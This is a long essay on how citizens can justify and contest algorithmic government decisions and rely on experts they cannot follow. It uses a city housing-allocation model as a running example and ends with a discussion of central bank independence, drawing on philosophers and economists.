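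Others have tried to derive a stricter requirement from public reason, which demands grounds that every reasonable citizen could accept. They argue that people are owed reasons for decisions about their vital interests, and that only explainable AI can provide those reasons. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that public reason does not support this requirement, even in medicine, where the interests at stake are as vital as any. In its most plausible form, public reason requires a government to give reasons for permitting a system. A regulator might justify permitting a tool for reading scans on the grounds that, in trials, it found more cancers than doctors did and raised no more false alarms. Reasonable citizens can assess that argument without knowing how the tool reads a scan.

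Da Silva seems right that the argument from public reason to explainable AI is missing a step. But the regulator's answer is harder to apply to housing, because residents may disagree about what counts as "urgent need", whereas nearly everyone agrees that a scan should detect cancer. The city would have to defend what it chose to predict as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

### The person who wants to object

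In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that individuals have their own claim to an explanation. She begins with Josef K., the central character of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge on which the state arrests and executes him. He cannot show that he is innocent, and he could not have avoided breaking a rule he did not know. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid.

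Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people can have evidence of unfair treatment and still not know enough to challenge it. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each employer used a personality test and rejected him, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would have done nothing, because they would not know what the test was supposed to measure or why employers thought it relevant.

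A right also must not overburden those who have to respect it. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, and general information about how people can satisfy them. Since many people could not use even this on their own, she also calls for free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare, applicants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

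Being able to plan around the rules matters less for housing support than for a job or a loan, because if the model really measures need, the surest way to score 70 is to become needier. The mother wants to be able to challenge a mistake. How much explanation Vredenburgh would require for her depends on whether the support is an entitlement or a scarce benefit. For high-stakes entitlements, Vredenburgh rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. For scarce benefits, she allows more abstract explanations, as long as applicants are on an equal footing. The housing law promises support to everyone in urgent need but funds it for only 6,000 households, so it is unclear which standard applies.

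Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that the necessary explanations exist. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a mortgage because of her short loan history. To judge whether this is fair, she has to know why loan history counts. It might show how responsibly people borrow, or it might only show how rich they are. She could ask a bank manager for reasons, but a model has none, and Taylor compares asking it for them to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. In complex systems, it may be impossible even to identify which factors made the difference. A right to explanation would also subject companies and governments to far more scrutiny than their human decision-makers ever faced.

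Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or reinforces racist policies, people have enough grounds to object without finding the cause inside the system. Judging outcomes can reveal problems that no applicant could see in her own letter. For example, if the housing model refused disabled tenants more often than other tenants at the same risk, only a comparison of many cases would show it.

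Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. The mother cannot learn from a table of refusals whether the agency recorded her eviction notice, nor can anyone use the table to settle which differences between groups are unfair. The objection that machines have no reasons also overlooks the people who set them up. Residents can ask the company and the agency why they chose homelessness within a year.

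### How explanations shift power

Pamuk also wants explanations from these people. She reaches this view by asking how different kinds of explanation change the balance of power between citizens, officials and experts.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in a person's data would have changed the result. It is popular because ordinary people can understand it and nobody has to examine the model's inner workings or reveal trade secrets. Its defenders say that it gives people control over their lives. Suppose the mother learns from her letter that a phone contract would have raised her score to 70. She can act on that, but the agency has also gained influence over how she spends her money, and with an eviction approaching she can hardly ignore its advice. Other changes might have worked as well, and whoever designed the explanation decided which one she would hear about. The designer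 may have chosen the change that seemed best for her, which is paternalistic, or let the software pick the smallest numerical change without anyone considering her interests.

Pamuk imagines a child protection tool that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol, getting mental health treatment or moving house. Most parents would try to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. A caseworker might make the same demands, but parents could argue with her. Parents who obey the tool also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The tool's explanation also attributes the decision to something about the parents, which draws attention away from whether the system is fair.

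This objection is strong against using counterfactuals as advice but weaker against using them as a test. Lazar suggests checking whether the system treats two cases alike when they differ in race but match in every relevant respect. Running that comparison gives an auditor no power over how applicants live.

Technical transparency has a different problem, which is that it makes the public depend on experts. Governments can disclose a model's structure and data, and engineers can build a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the opaque one and indicates which inputs mattered most. But the surrogate is only an approximation, and the engineers decide what to simplify. Most people get a mass of technical detail that they can't interpret themselves, and the experts who interpret it for them often work for the company that built the tool. These experts have their own interests, and they also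 make moral judgements, for instance about what counts as bias. Pamuk accepts that transparency is better than secrecy and can help people contest decisions, but she objects that it gives the most power to experts, whom the public has few ways to hold to account.

### Justifying the system

Counterfactuals and technical transparency explain only individual outcomes and the decision rule. Pamuk places the burden of justification on three of the five aspects of a decision that a government could justify: what the system optimises, how its makers trained it and how well, and how it affects society. A system-level justification defends these three aspects.

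She has two reasons for this. First, an algorithm can satisfy existing legal standards fairly easily, because it is by definition a rule. But machine learning also sorts people in new ways and so creates new winners and losers, much as a new budget or benefits law does. Existing law cannot settle whether the new distribution is fair, so citizens have to debate it politically. Second, the last three aspects involve choices that people made for a purpose, so officials can defend them in ordinary language even if nobody can make sense of the link between prepaid phones and homelessness.

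Pamuk does not expect the defence to convince everyone. She objects that public reason, which justifies decisions by what idealised citizens would accept, leaves actual citizens with little to do. In her view, officials may appeal to their own party's values, and the public can then challenge them in parliamentary hearings, in the press or on the street. Under the "Catch and Revoke" visa policy, a counterfactual explanation would show students which phrases to delete and frighten others into silence. Pamuk would rather know how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whose speech they used to train the system, and how the government weighs wrongly revoked visas against missed terrorist sympathisers.

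Her most successful example comes from Britain, where the government cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It instead assigned grades using an algorithm, which did not involve machine learning, based on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Counterfactual explanations would have encouraged those students to work even harder, adding to the burden on the people the system had treated worst. A list of variables would have shown that school size affected grades, but not whether it was fair to let it do so.

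The government's account of its aims was more useful. It had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years, and the designers had built the algorithm to do this. The public could now connect the losses to particular choices and the people who had made them. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

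Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. She thinks the algorithm met his procedural criteria, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. Lazar treats good aims as a separate requirement, so he could reply that the government had the right to assign the grades but used it badly. On that reading, system-level justification did not determine whether the government had the right to decide, but it gave the public a way to correct how that right was used. The public was also unusually well placed to do this, because a whole year group received its results together and students could compare them with the grades they had expected. Tenants who receive refusal letters at different times may never discover that others are in the same position.

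Allegheny County disclosed a great deal about its child welfare tool but did not justify the system. The disclosures led to a dispute among academics about whether the tool was biased. According to Pamuk, county officials did not publicly state their goals, the trade-offs they accepted and the effects on different groups in a forum that the most affected families could reach. The tool's designers said that it would increase accuracy and equity, which hardly anyone opposes. A harder question is how many families the county is willing to investigate needlessly to find one child in danger.

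Families could discuss that question without technical training. But to judge the tool's effects on society, they would also need to know whether its predictions contain racial disparities, and for that they would have to rely on the same researchers who disagree with one another. System-level justification helps citizens ask experts better questions, but citizens still depend on the experts' answers. Pamuk adds that this kind of justification requires an engaged public and effective ways to sanction officials.

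### What the refused applicant still needs

Suppose the housing agency follows Pamuk's advice. At a public hearing, it explains why it chose to predict homelessness within a year and admits that the model moves money from single men to large families. The council debates this and votes to continue. The mother attends and finds the policy reasonable, but she still doesn't know whether her own score is right. A clerk may not have entered her eviction notice, and she couldn't learn that from any defence of the policy. Pamuk leaves violations of individual rights to the courts, but the mother needs some information about her own case to know whether to go to court.

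In some systems, an explanation of the general rule is enough. As Vredenburgh notes, once campaigners had publicised how Robodebt calculated income, people could correct mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own notices. A seasonal worker could see that the assumption of a steady income was false for her. The housing model has no such simple rule. The agency could instead give the mother the data it used about her and let her take her case to a caseworker, who would ignore the score and decide whether the household is "in urgent need" under the statute. If the caseworker also refused her, the mother would at least have a reason she could dispute.

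This would be expensive. The agency refuses 14,000 applications a year, so if one applicant in ten appealed, caseworkers would have to read 1,400 files with enough time and independence to disagree with the model. The agency also has only enough money for 6,000 households, so unless it kept some in reserve, each successful appeal would take support away from another family. The caseworker might find that the mother's need is urgent and still be unable to explain why a family with a score of 70 should come first.

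If the agency cannot show that those six points reflect a real difference in need, it might do better to hold a lottery among the applicants near the cut-off. Taylor points out that when a decision is random, people at least know they can do nothing more to change it. The mother would still have no reason why another family got the money, but the agency would no longer claim to have one.

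## How can people rightly rely on experts they cannot follow?

Before the council votes on whether to keep the housing model, it hears from two statisticians. One, from the software company, says the model finds families at risk better than caseworkers do. The other, from the local university, says it does not and that the company tested it badly. No councillor has the training to check either claim, and most of the residents who elected the council know even less. People face the same problem whenever they see a doctor or read about the climate, and philosophers thought about it long before governments began to use AI.

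### Believing what one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that a layperson can be rational in believing something if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She may not have looked into the matter, be able to do so, or understand the expert's evidence. Her evidence is about the expert, for example that he has studied the subject for years. If that were not enough, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

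Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors. Around 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number, and nobody could have done the experiment alone. A government that relied only on findings that one person fully understood would have to ignore much of modern science.

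Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections but should let the expert judge them, even if she still finds them convincing. She can rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly.

This argument is about belief and does not by itself justify giving experts any power. A councillor can accept a statistician's estimate of how many families will lose their homes without giving the statistician a say in which families the city should help. Hardwig also grants that laypeople have no method for deciding between experts who disagree, so they have to suspend belief or, if they cannot, choose a view for non-rational reasons. Because the council has to vote, it needs a better way to decide between experts.

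### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that laypeople can sometimes make a justified choice about which experts to trust. They can draw on five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who know the field (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments can help even a listener who cannot judge whether they are sound. If the university statistician answers every point the company makes, and the company's statistician never answers hers, a councillor has some reason to think the university statistician knows more. Goldman warns that this evidence can mislead, because a well-coached witness can seem quick and confident without knowing much.

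The number of experts on each side matters only if they have formed their views at least partly independently. Suppose a councillor initially thinks the model is as likely to work as not. She believes the company's statistician has an 80% chance of endorsing it if it works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. His endorsement is twice as likely if the model works, so it should raise her confidence from 50% to 67%. If a second, equally reliable statistician endorses the model after studying separate data, her confidence should rise to 80%. But if the second statistician just repeats what the first one says, her confidence should stay at 67%, and ten more like him would make no difference. Goldman shows that this holds even for a follower who agrees only some of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether the first expert is right or wrong.

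A layperson can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's errors. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap might exist because companies paid for studies of their more promising drugs, but knowing only who funded a study would still have been useful to a reader. It is much harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, for example because everyone in it depends on the same source of funding.

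Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can often tell whether an expert was right, because many claims that are hard to assess at first become easy to check later. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people do not. Once laypeople have identified a few experts this way, they can also place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

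This is another reason for the agency to publish the housing model's track record, as Raz's account of authority requires. But the councillors may not have that evidence when they need it. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often an expert witness has been right, and a council buying its first model has no local record to check.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic. She argues that a democracy can legitimately base policy on science that its citizens do not understand, provided they can judge which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. Her criteria are meant for anyone with a high school education and access to the web:

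- **Expertise.** Scientists who regularly publish research in the field deserve much more weight than scientists from other fields, and its recognised leaders deserve the most.
- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents all count against a person.
- **Responsibility.** Experts should answer to other people who study the subject. It counts against them if they avoid peer review, refuse without good reason to share their data, or repeat a claim after others have refuted it.
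- **Consensus.** Laypeople should look for reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements by leading scientific bodies. Until the trustworthy experts agree, laypeople should suspend judgement.

Anderson illustrates the test of responsibility with someone who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist lists a series of ancestors of the whale, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier has not answered. But if the denier had replied that the fossils were reptiles, he would have given the right kind of answer, and the listener would have needed other evidence to learn that it was false.

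Anderson applies her criteria to climate change, using only information from a simple web search. In one survey of research papers, 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. Many Americans still doubted the scientists. Anderson attributes this to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. Citizens may therefore be able to recognise good experts but fail to do so.

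Climate change is also an unusually favourable case, because thousands of scientists have studied it for decades. Perhaps three people have evaluated the housing model, and one of them works for the company. The council therefore has no expert consensus to rely on, and it cannot wait for one to form. It can still ask whether the company has let outsiders examine its data. On Anderson's criteria, a refusal without good reason would count against the company's claims, even if nobody on the council could have understood the data.

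### Aims for citizens, means for experts

According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks voters should choose the aims of government but not the means. He considers them competent to choose aims, but they would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to know how best to achieve them. He prefers limiting what voters decide to having government do less, which some people favor so that voters have less to understand. He thinks citizens lack the necessary knowledge because they have full-time jobs, not because they lack talent.

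In *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Ivanković (2015) quotes Christiano as saying that citizens are "essentially in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims. These include the trade-offs between aims, such as how much safety people would give up for more freedom. Citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups put together. They also have an indirect role in checking whether the government is pursuing the aims they chose.

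The public can rightly rely on such experts through a chain of people who each understand part of what the next person knows. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who combines it with some law and politics and explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public. Nobody needs to understand everything, although each step loses some detail and gives someone a chance to distort the message. In the housing case, residents would decide that the city should prevent homelessness and how much of its budget to spend on it. The agency and its statisticians would decide whether to use a model and how to build it.

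This division is hard to maintain because a choice of means usually involves choices about aims. A statistician can set the model to miss fewer families who will lose their homes, but the city will then spend more of its money on families who would have managed without help. Deciding how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid one of the other is a value judgement, even though it appears in the model as a technical setting. Anderson similarly argues that value judgements can properly play a part in building and assessing scientific theories, that scientists have no special expertise in making them, and that ordinary people are entitled to object to them.

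People also discover their aims partly by seeing what the means involve. A resident might support preventing homelessness until she learns that the model examines applicants' phone contracts, and then find that privacy matters more to her than she had thought. Experts can influence this process by how they describe the options. Ivanković draws on research into framing effects, which shows that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The expert who writes the summary could therefore help to choose the aim, since residents might approve of a model that "finds seven in ten families at risk" but reject the same model if told that it "misses three in ten".

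Christiano's division can still work if experts return the value choices they encounter to citizens or their representatives. The statistician could give the council three settings, with the number of families each would help and miss, and let it choose. But she has to notice that the setting is a question of values and want the council to answer it. Residents depend on her values as well as her knowledge for everything she decides herself.

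### Is this blind deference?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she defines deference as blind when a person has no reason to expect the agent she defers to to decide as she would have if she had considered the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, because for all she knows, the candidate could go either way on everything she cares about.

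On this definition, people who know nothing about a subject can still defer without doing so blindly. A tenant who can't explain the housing model might have good reason to think that the tenants' union shares her concerns and has looked into the model. A voter who has carefully chosen the most competent decision-maker may still defer blindly, because she can't tell from competence alone whether the decisions will fit her interests and values.

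Lafont also denies that the power to revoke a delegation is enough. If it were, she argues, citizens who authorised a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could change their minds later. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the power to revoke can replace understanding.

*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies that deference to technical experts, for example on climate engineering, is not blind because people can give a reason for it, namely that experts know more. That is a good answer when the question is purely factual and the experts are honest, but it is less convincing when they also have to decide something. An engineer may know exactly how high a flood barrier has to be for each level of risk and still accept a level that people living by the river would not.

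In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) objects that Lafont leaves out too many of the possibilities between deferring blindly and fully endorsing every law. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because he gives the orders, but also because they judge that someone must coordinate the evacuation and that he is the obvious person to do it. Voters take cues from parties, trade unions and newspapers they have reason to trust. Goodin thinks such people make another's judgement their own, because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow and how far.

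Lafont and Goodin agree about many cases. For example, both accept that someone is not deferring blindly if she follows the majority because she expects this to get her what she wants most often. They disagree about people who defer only because they expect the decision to be correct. Goodin counts this as using one's own judgement, but Lafont thinks it can still be blind. She makes the same objection to giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide. Lafont's test seems better for the housing model, because residents disagree about what a correct decision would be. Even a resident who is impressed by the agency's statisticians needs some reason to think they will agree with her about what is urgent.

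### What a listener has to know

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins ask when people who know little can learn what they need from someone who knows more. They argue that a speaker can persuade a listener if she believes that he knows something she doesn't and shares some of her interests. Both beliefs are necessary, because a speaker who shares her interests may know nothing useful, and a knowledgeable speaker whose interests conflict with hers might mislead her. They must also be true, because if she is wrong about the speaker, he may persuade her of something false.

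Institutions can substitute for common interests. If someone is likely to verify what the speaker says, or if the speaker faces a penalty for lying, the listener has a reason to believe him even though they want different things. The listener can also learn from the speaker's effort, since people seldom go to great expense over something that does not matter to them. The council could therefore get useful information from the software company without trusting its motives. It could hire an auditor to repeat the company's tests, and write a contract under which the company repays part of its fee if the model does worse than the company promised.

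Lupia had already found evidence that voters use shortcuts of this kind. In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals to reform car insurance. The insurance industry spent more than $60 million on the campaign, and few voters could have mastered the details. For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking how they had voted, what they knew about the proposals' content, and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported.

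Voters who knew little about the content of the proposals but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently. Many drivers wanted lower premiums and assumed that insurers did not, so they could treat the industry's support for a proposal as a reason to vote against it. In the official count, the industry's main proposal received about a quarter of the votes, while Proposition 103, which required insurers to cut their rates and which the industry opposed, passed with 51%.

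The survey covers one county and one election, and Lupia did not randomly assign voters to learn the industry's position, so those who knew it may have followed politics more closely in other ways. Well-informed people can also be mistaken, so voting as they do is not necessarily voting correctly. But the study suggests that voters can learn from someone whose interests are opposed to theirs, provided they know which side he is on and that he understands what is at stake for him.

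### When to delegate to a biased agent

Someone who follows an expert's advice still makes the final decision. Economists have modelled when it is better to let the expert decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice from a biased expert in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and Wouter Dessein compared such advice with delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

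Suppose the council has to decide how much to spend on emergency housing this winter. Given the council's aims, the right amount lies somewhere between 0 and 1 million, and every amount in that range is equally likely. Only the agency knows the right amount. The council's loss from a mistake is the square of the difference, in millions, between what the city spends and what it should have spent, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agency also wants spending to fit the conditions, but it always prefers to spend more than the council would by an amount *b*, which is the agency's bias. The model allows spending outside this range to keep the arithmetic simple.

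The council has three options:

- **Decide without information.** The best guess is 0.5, and the average cost is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **Delegate.** The agency spends exactly *b* too much every time, so the cost is *b*².
- **Ask the agency and then decide.** The agency cannot credibly name an exact figure, because if the council believed it, the agency would add *b*. It can credibly report only which of *N* intervals the right amount falls in. The average cost is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The first part is the cost of vagueness, and the second arises because the bias makes the intervals unequal. The agency can use *N* intervals only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, so advice becomes vaguer as the bias grows.

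| Average cost to the council | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ask the agency and then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegate | 0.010 | 0.090 |

With a bias of 0.1, the agency can credibly report only whether the right amount is below or above 0.3. The council responds by spending 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported interval. The dividing line has to be at 0.3 because an agency that knows the right amount is 0.3 wants to spend 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. This advice is much better than none, but the expected loss from delegation is only a third as large. The council does better to accept a small, predictable overspend than to keep the decision and lose most of what the agency knows.

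With a bias of 0.3, the agency would always report the higher interval, so the council learns nothing by asking. Delegation is then slightly worse than guessing. The two are equal at a bias of about 0.29, and below that delegation is the best of the three options. Delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information, because with two or more intervals the second part of the loss from advice is already at least *b*², the entire loss from delegation, before the loss from vagueness is added.

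These results assume that the council knows *b*. If it does not, the expected loss from delegation is the average of *b*², which equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. Suppose the agency is equally likely to want 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little. Its average bias is zero, but the loss from delegation is still 0.09, because the city will be wrong by 0.3 either way. If the council expects a bias of 0.1, delegation beats guessing only if the standard deviation around that estimate is less than about 0.27.

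When a principal does not know which way an expert leans, the best option can be to ask for advice and keep the decision. A council may not know whether its agency wants to overspend or underspend by 0.3. An agency that wants to overspend will report "high" unless the right amount is below 0.2, and one that wants to underspend will report "low" unless it is above 0.8. A report of "high" still makes it more likely that the right amount is high. If the council spends 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low", its average loss falls to about 0.058.

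The council needs to know how far the agency's aims differ from its own, and how sure it can be of that. It never needs to know how the agency works out the right amount. This supports Lafont's emphasis on alignment, since even a perfectly informed agent can be a bad delegate if nobody knows what it wants. People can often estimate an official's bias from her employer, her party or her past decisions, but it is much less clear that they can estimate an AI's.

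The three options leave out setting limits, which real principals can usually do. If the council lets an agency with a known bias of 0.3 spend whatever it likes up to 0.7, the average loss falls to 0.054, well below the loss from guessing. The ceiling limits overspending when the right amount is high, but still lets the agency use its knowledge when the right amount is low. So limits can justify delegating to an agent that should not have full discretion, although the council must know the agent's bias to set the ceiling correctly.

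The model also assumes that the agency knows the right amount exactly. If it acts on estimates that have no systematic error but a standard deviation of 0.3, the average loss from delegation rises by 0.09, and even an agency with a bias of 0.1 becomes worse than guessing. The council therefore also needs evidence of competence, which a track record can provide even if the council cannot follow the agency's reasoning. A bias that varies from case to case is harder to deal with. An agency might spend the right amount overall but neglect one district every winter, which a councillor who looked only at the total would not notice.

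These sums don't establish that the agency has a right to decide, and the mother with the eviction notice couldn't learn from them why it refused her. They also treat the council as a single person with a single aim. If the agency wants to spend 0.1 more than the council does, and one resident wants the city to spend 0.2 less than the council does, the agency's bias relative to her is 0.3. Delegating is best for the council, but her average loss would be lower, about 0.071 instead of 0.09, if the council asked the agency for advice and made the decision itself. The model offers no way to decide whose loss should count.

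## How much must the public understand about a central bank?

A central bank steers short-term interest rates, which affect mortgages, hiring and eventually prices. Legislatures leave these decisions to appointed officials partly because they expect those officials to want something different from elected politicians. This is almost the opposite of the emergency housing example, where the council did best with an agency whose aims were close to its own. Hardly any voters can follow the central bank's decisions, yet most democracies treat the arrangement as normal.

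### Why politicians give up the interest rate

A policy is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it but good reason to abandon it once people have acted on the announcement. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon later developed the idea for inflation.

Suppose firms and workers agree on wages every January, based on the inflation they expect that year. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour turns out cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. Say unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government would like 2% inflation and 3% unemployment, and it measures its loss by squaring each rate's distance from its target and adding the two squares.

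If the government promises 2% inflation and keeps the promise, its loss is 0² + 2² = 4. But once wages are set, it can raise inflation to 3%, which brings unemployment down to 4% and reduces the loss to 1² + 1² = 2. The next January, people expect 3% inflation, so the government has to raise it further to surprise them again.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment |
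|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 3.5% | 3.75% | 4.75% |
| 4% | 4% | 5% |

Inflation stops rising at 4%, where the government would lose as much from raising it further as it would gain from the extra jobs. Unemployment is back at 5%, and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8, twice what it would have been if the government had kept its word. Returning to 2% inflation while wages still assume 4% would push unemployment up to 7%. If people understand the government's incentives from the start, they expect 4% immediately, so the government doesn't get even one year of extra jobs.

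The government in this example needs someone else to make the decision. Better advice would not help, because the government already knows exactly how the economy works and may want the same things as its voters. Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. An official who cared only about the 2% target would deliver 2% inflation and 5% unemployment, the best result the government can sustain.

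In the early 1990s, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without clearly slower growth or higher unemployment. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause. Powerful groups that oppose inflation, especially in finance, may bring about both an independent central bank and low inflation. If Posen is right, a law that protects central bankers achieves little without political support.

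Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, adds a constitutional argument in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*. He points out that the power to create money is also a hidden power to tax, because unexpected inflation reduces the value of savings and of the government's debts. Parliaments long ago won the right to approve taxes. A president or prime minister who controlled the money supply could tax without their approval, so Tucker thinks the elected executive is the last body that should have this power.

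Legislatures usually let a central bank choose how to pursue a goal but don't let it set the goal. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. Elsewhere, central banks have more say over the goal. Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. Tucker complains that the Fed discussed this choice privately with members of Congress when it should have consulted the public. The EU treaties require price stability without defining it, so the European Central Bank (ECB) also chose its own number.

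### When may a democracy insulate an agency?

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when a democracy may give power to officials whom politicians can neither instruct nor easily dismiss. Expertise is not a sufficient reason. As Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts could publish advice and leave politicians to decide. The better reason is that insulated officials can commit to a goal that has wide support. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the book's seven conditions. In outline, a legislature may delegate in this way only after wide public debate, and only if:

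1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost;
3. politicians would struggle to commit credibly to a settled policy;
4. there is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power;
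6. the legislature can oversee both the agency's work and the arrangement as a whole;
7. society can give the officials enough esteem to keep them committed to the goal.

The seventh condition supplies something the economists' argument lacks, a reason for an unelected official to stick to the target. Tucker thinks officials will do so if they care more about being respected for carrying out their mandate than about short-term popularity or their next job. But people can't respect an official for meeting a target, or blame one for missing it, if they have never heard of it. Someone has to know the target, though it may be enough if other economists and legislators do.

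These conditions rule out delegating much of what governments do. The housing model would fail the fifth condition, because its purpose is to distribute money. Tucker doubts that many regulatory agencies meet all the conditions.

Tucker reconciles insulation with revocability by making revocation slow and public. A commitment that politicians can cancel whenever they like is worth little, so a minister cannot overrule this month's interest rate, but the legislature can rewrite or withdraw the mandate by passing a law. The ECB is an exception, because its mandate is in a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change.

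### Could a legislator explain it?

One of the book's rules for designing an agency is that legislators must understand any objective or formula they write into law, and that it must be "broadly comprehensible to the public". Tucker bases this on two kinds of accountability. The central bank answers to the legislature for how well it does its job, and legislators answer to voters for having given it that job. Legislators who do not understand what they delegated cannot ask the bank useful questions, so they cannot give its officials the praise or blame that is supposed to motivate them. They also cannot tell voters what they have done.

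Tucker tests this on two ways of constraining a central bank. A legislature could set a target for inflation, such as 2% a year, and let the bank choose the interest rate. Or it could fix the interest rate by a formula. The best-known formula, which John Taylor published in 1993, is:

interest rate = inflation + *r*\* + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × (output gap)

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain. The equilibrium real interest rate, *r*\*, is roughly the rate, after subtracting inflation, at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Taylor set it at 2%. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% below its sustainable level, the formula gives an interest rate of 3 + 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5%. If *r*\* is really 0.5%, it gives 3.5%. Nobody can observe *r*\*, and economists' estimates of it differ.

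Tucker doubts that legislators could explain *r*\*, the neutral real interest rate, but expects that they could tell an interested citizen why low and stable inflation is good and why a public target helps. Whether legislators need to understand the technical details was a practical question in the United States, where the House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 that would have required the Fed to compare its policy with a formula for setting interest rates.

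The formula would make individual decisions easier to follow, because anyone with the inputs could work out next month's interest rate and check whether the bank had set it. Under an inflation target, by contrast, even professional investors often fail to predict the bank's decision. Friedrich Hayek similarly preferred general rules because he thought people who live under a rule that officials apply mechanically are not subject to anyone's will. Tucker's test gives up some understanding of each decision so that legislators and citizens can understand the delegation itself.

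Tucker requires an objective that outsiders can monitor as well as understand. Anyone can understand an instruction to keep prices stable and employment full "over the medium to long term", but it would be hard to show that a bank had disobeyed it. An inflation target meets both requirements because it is a single number that people can compare with published statistics. Tucker expects that legislators could explain such a target, but he cites no test of whether they can.

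### What people know

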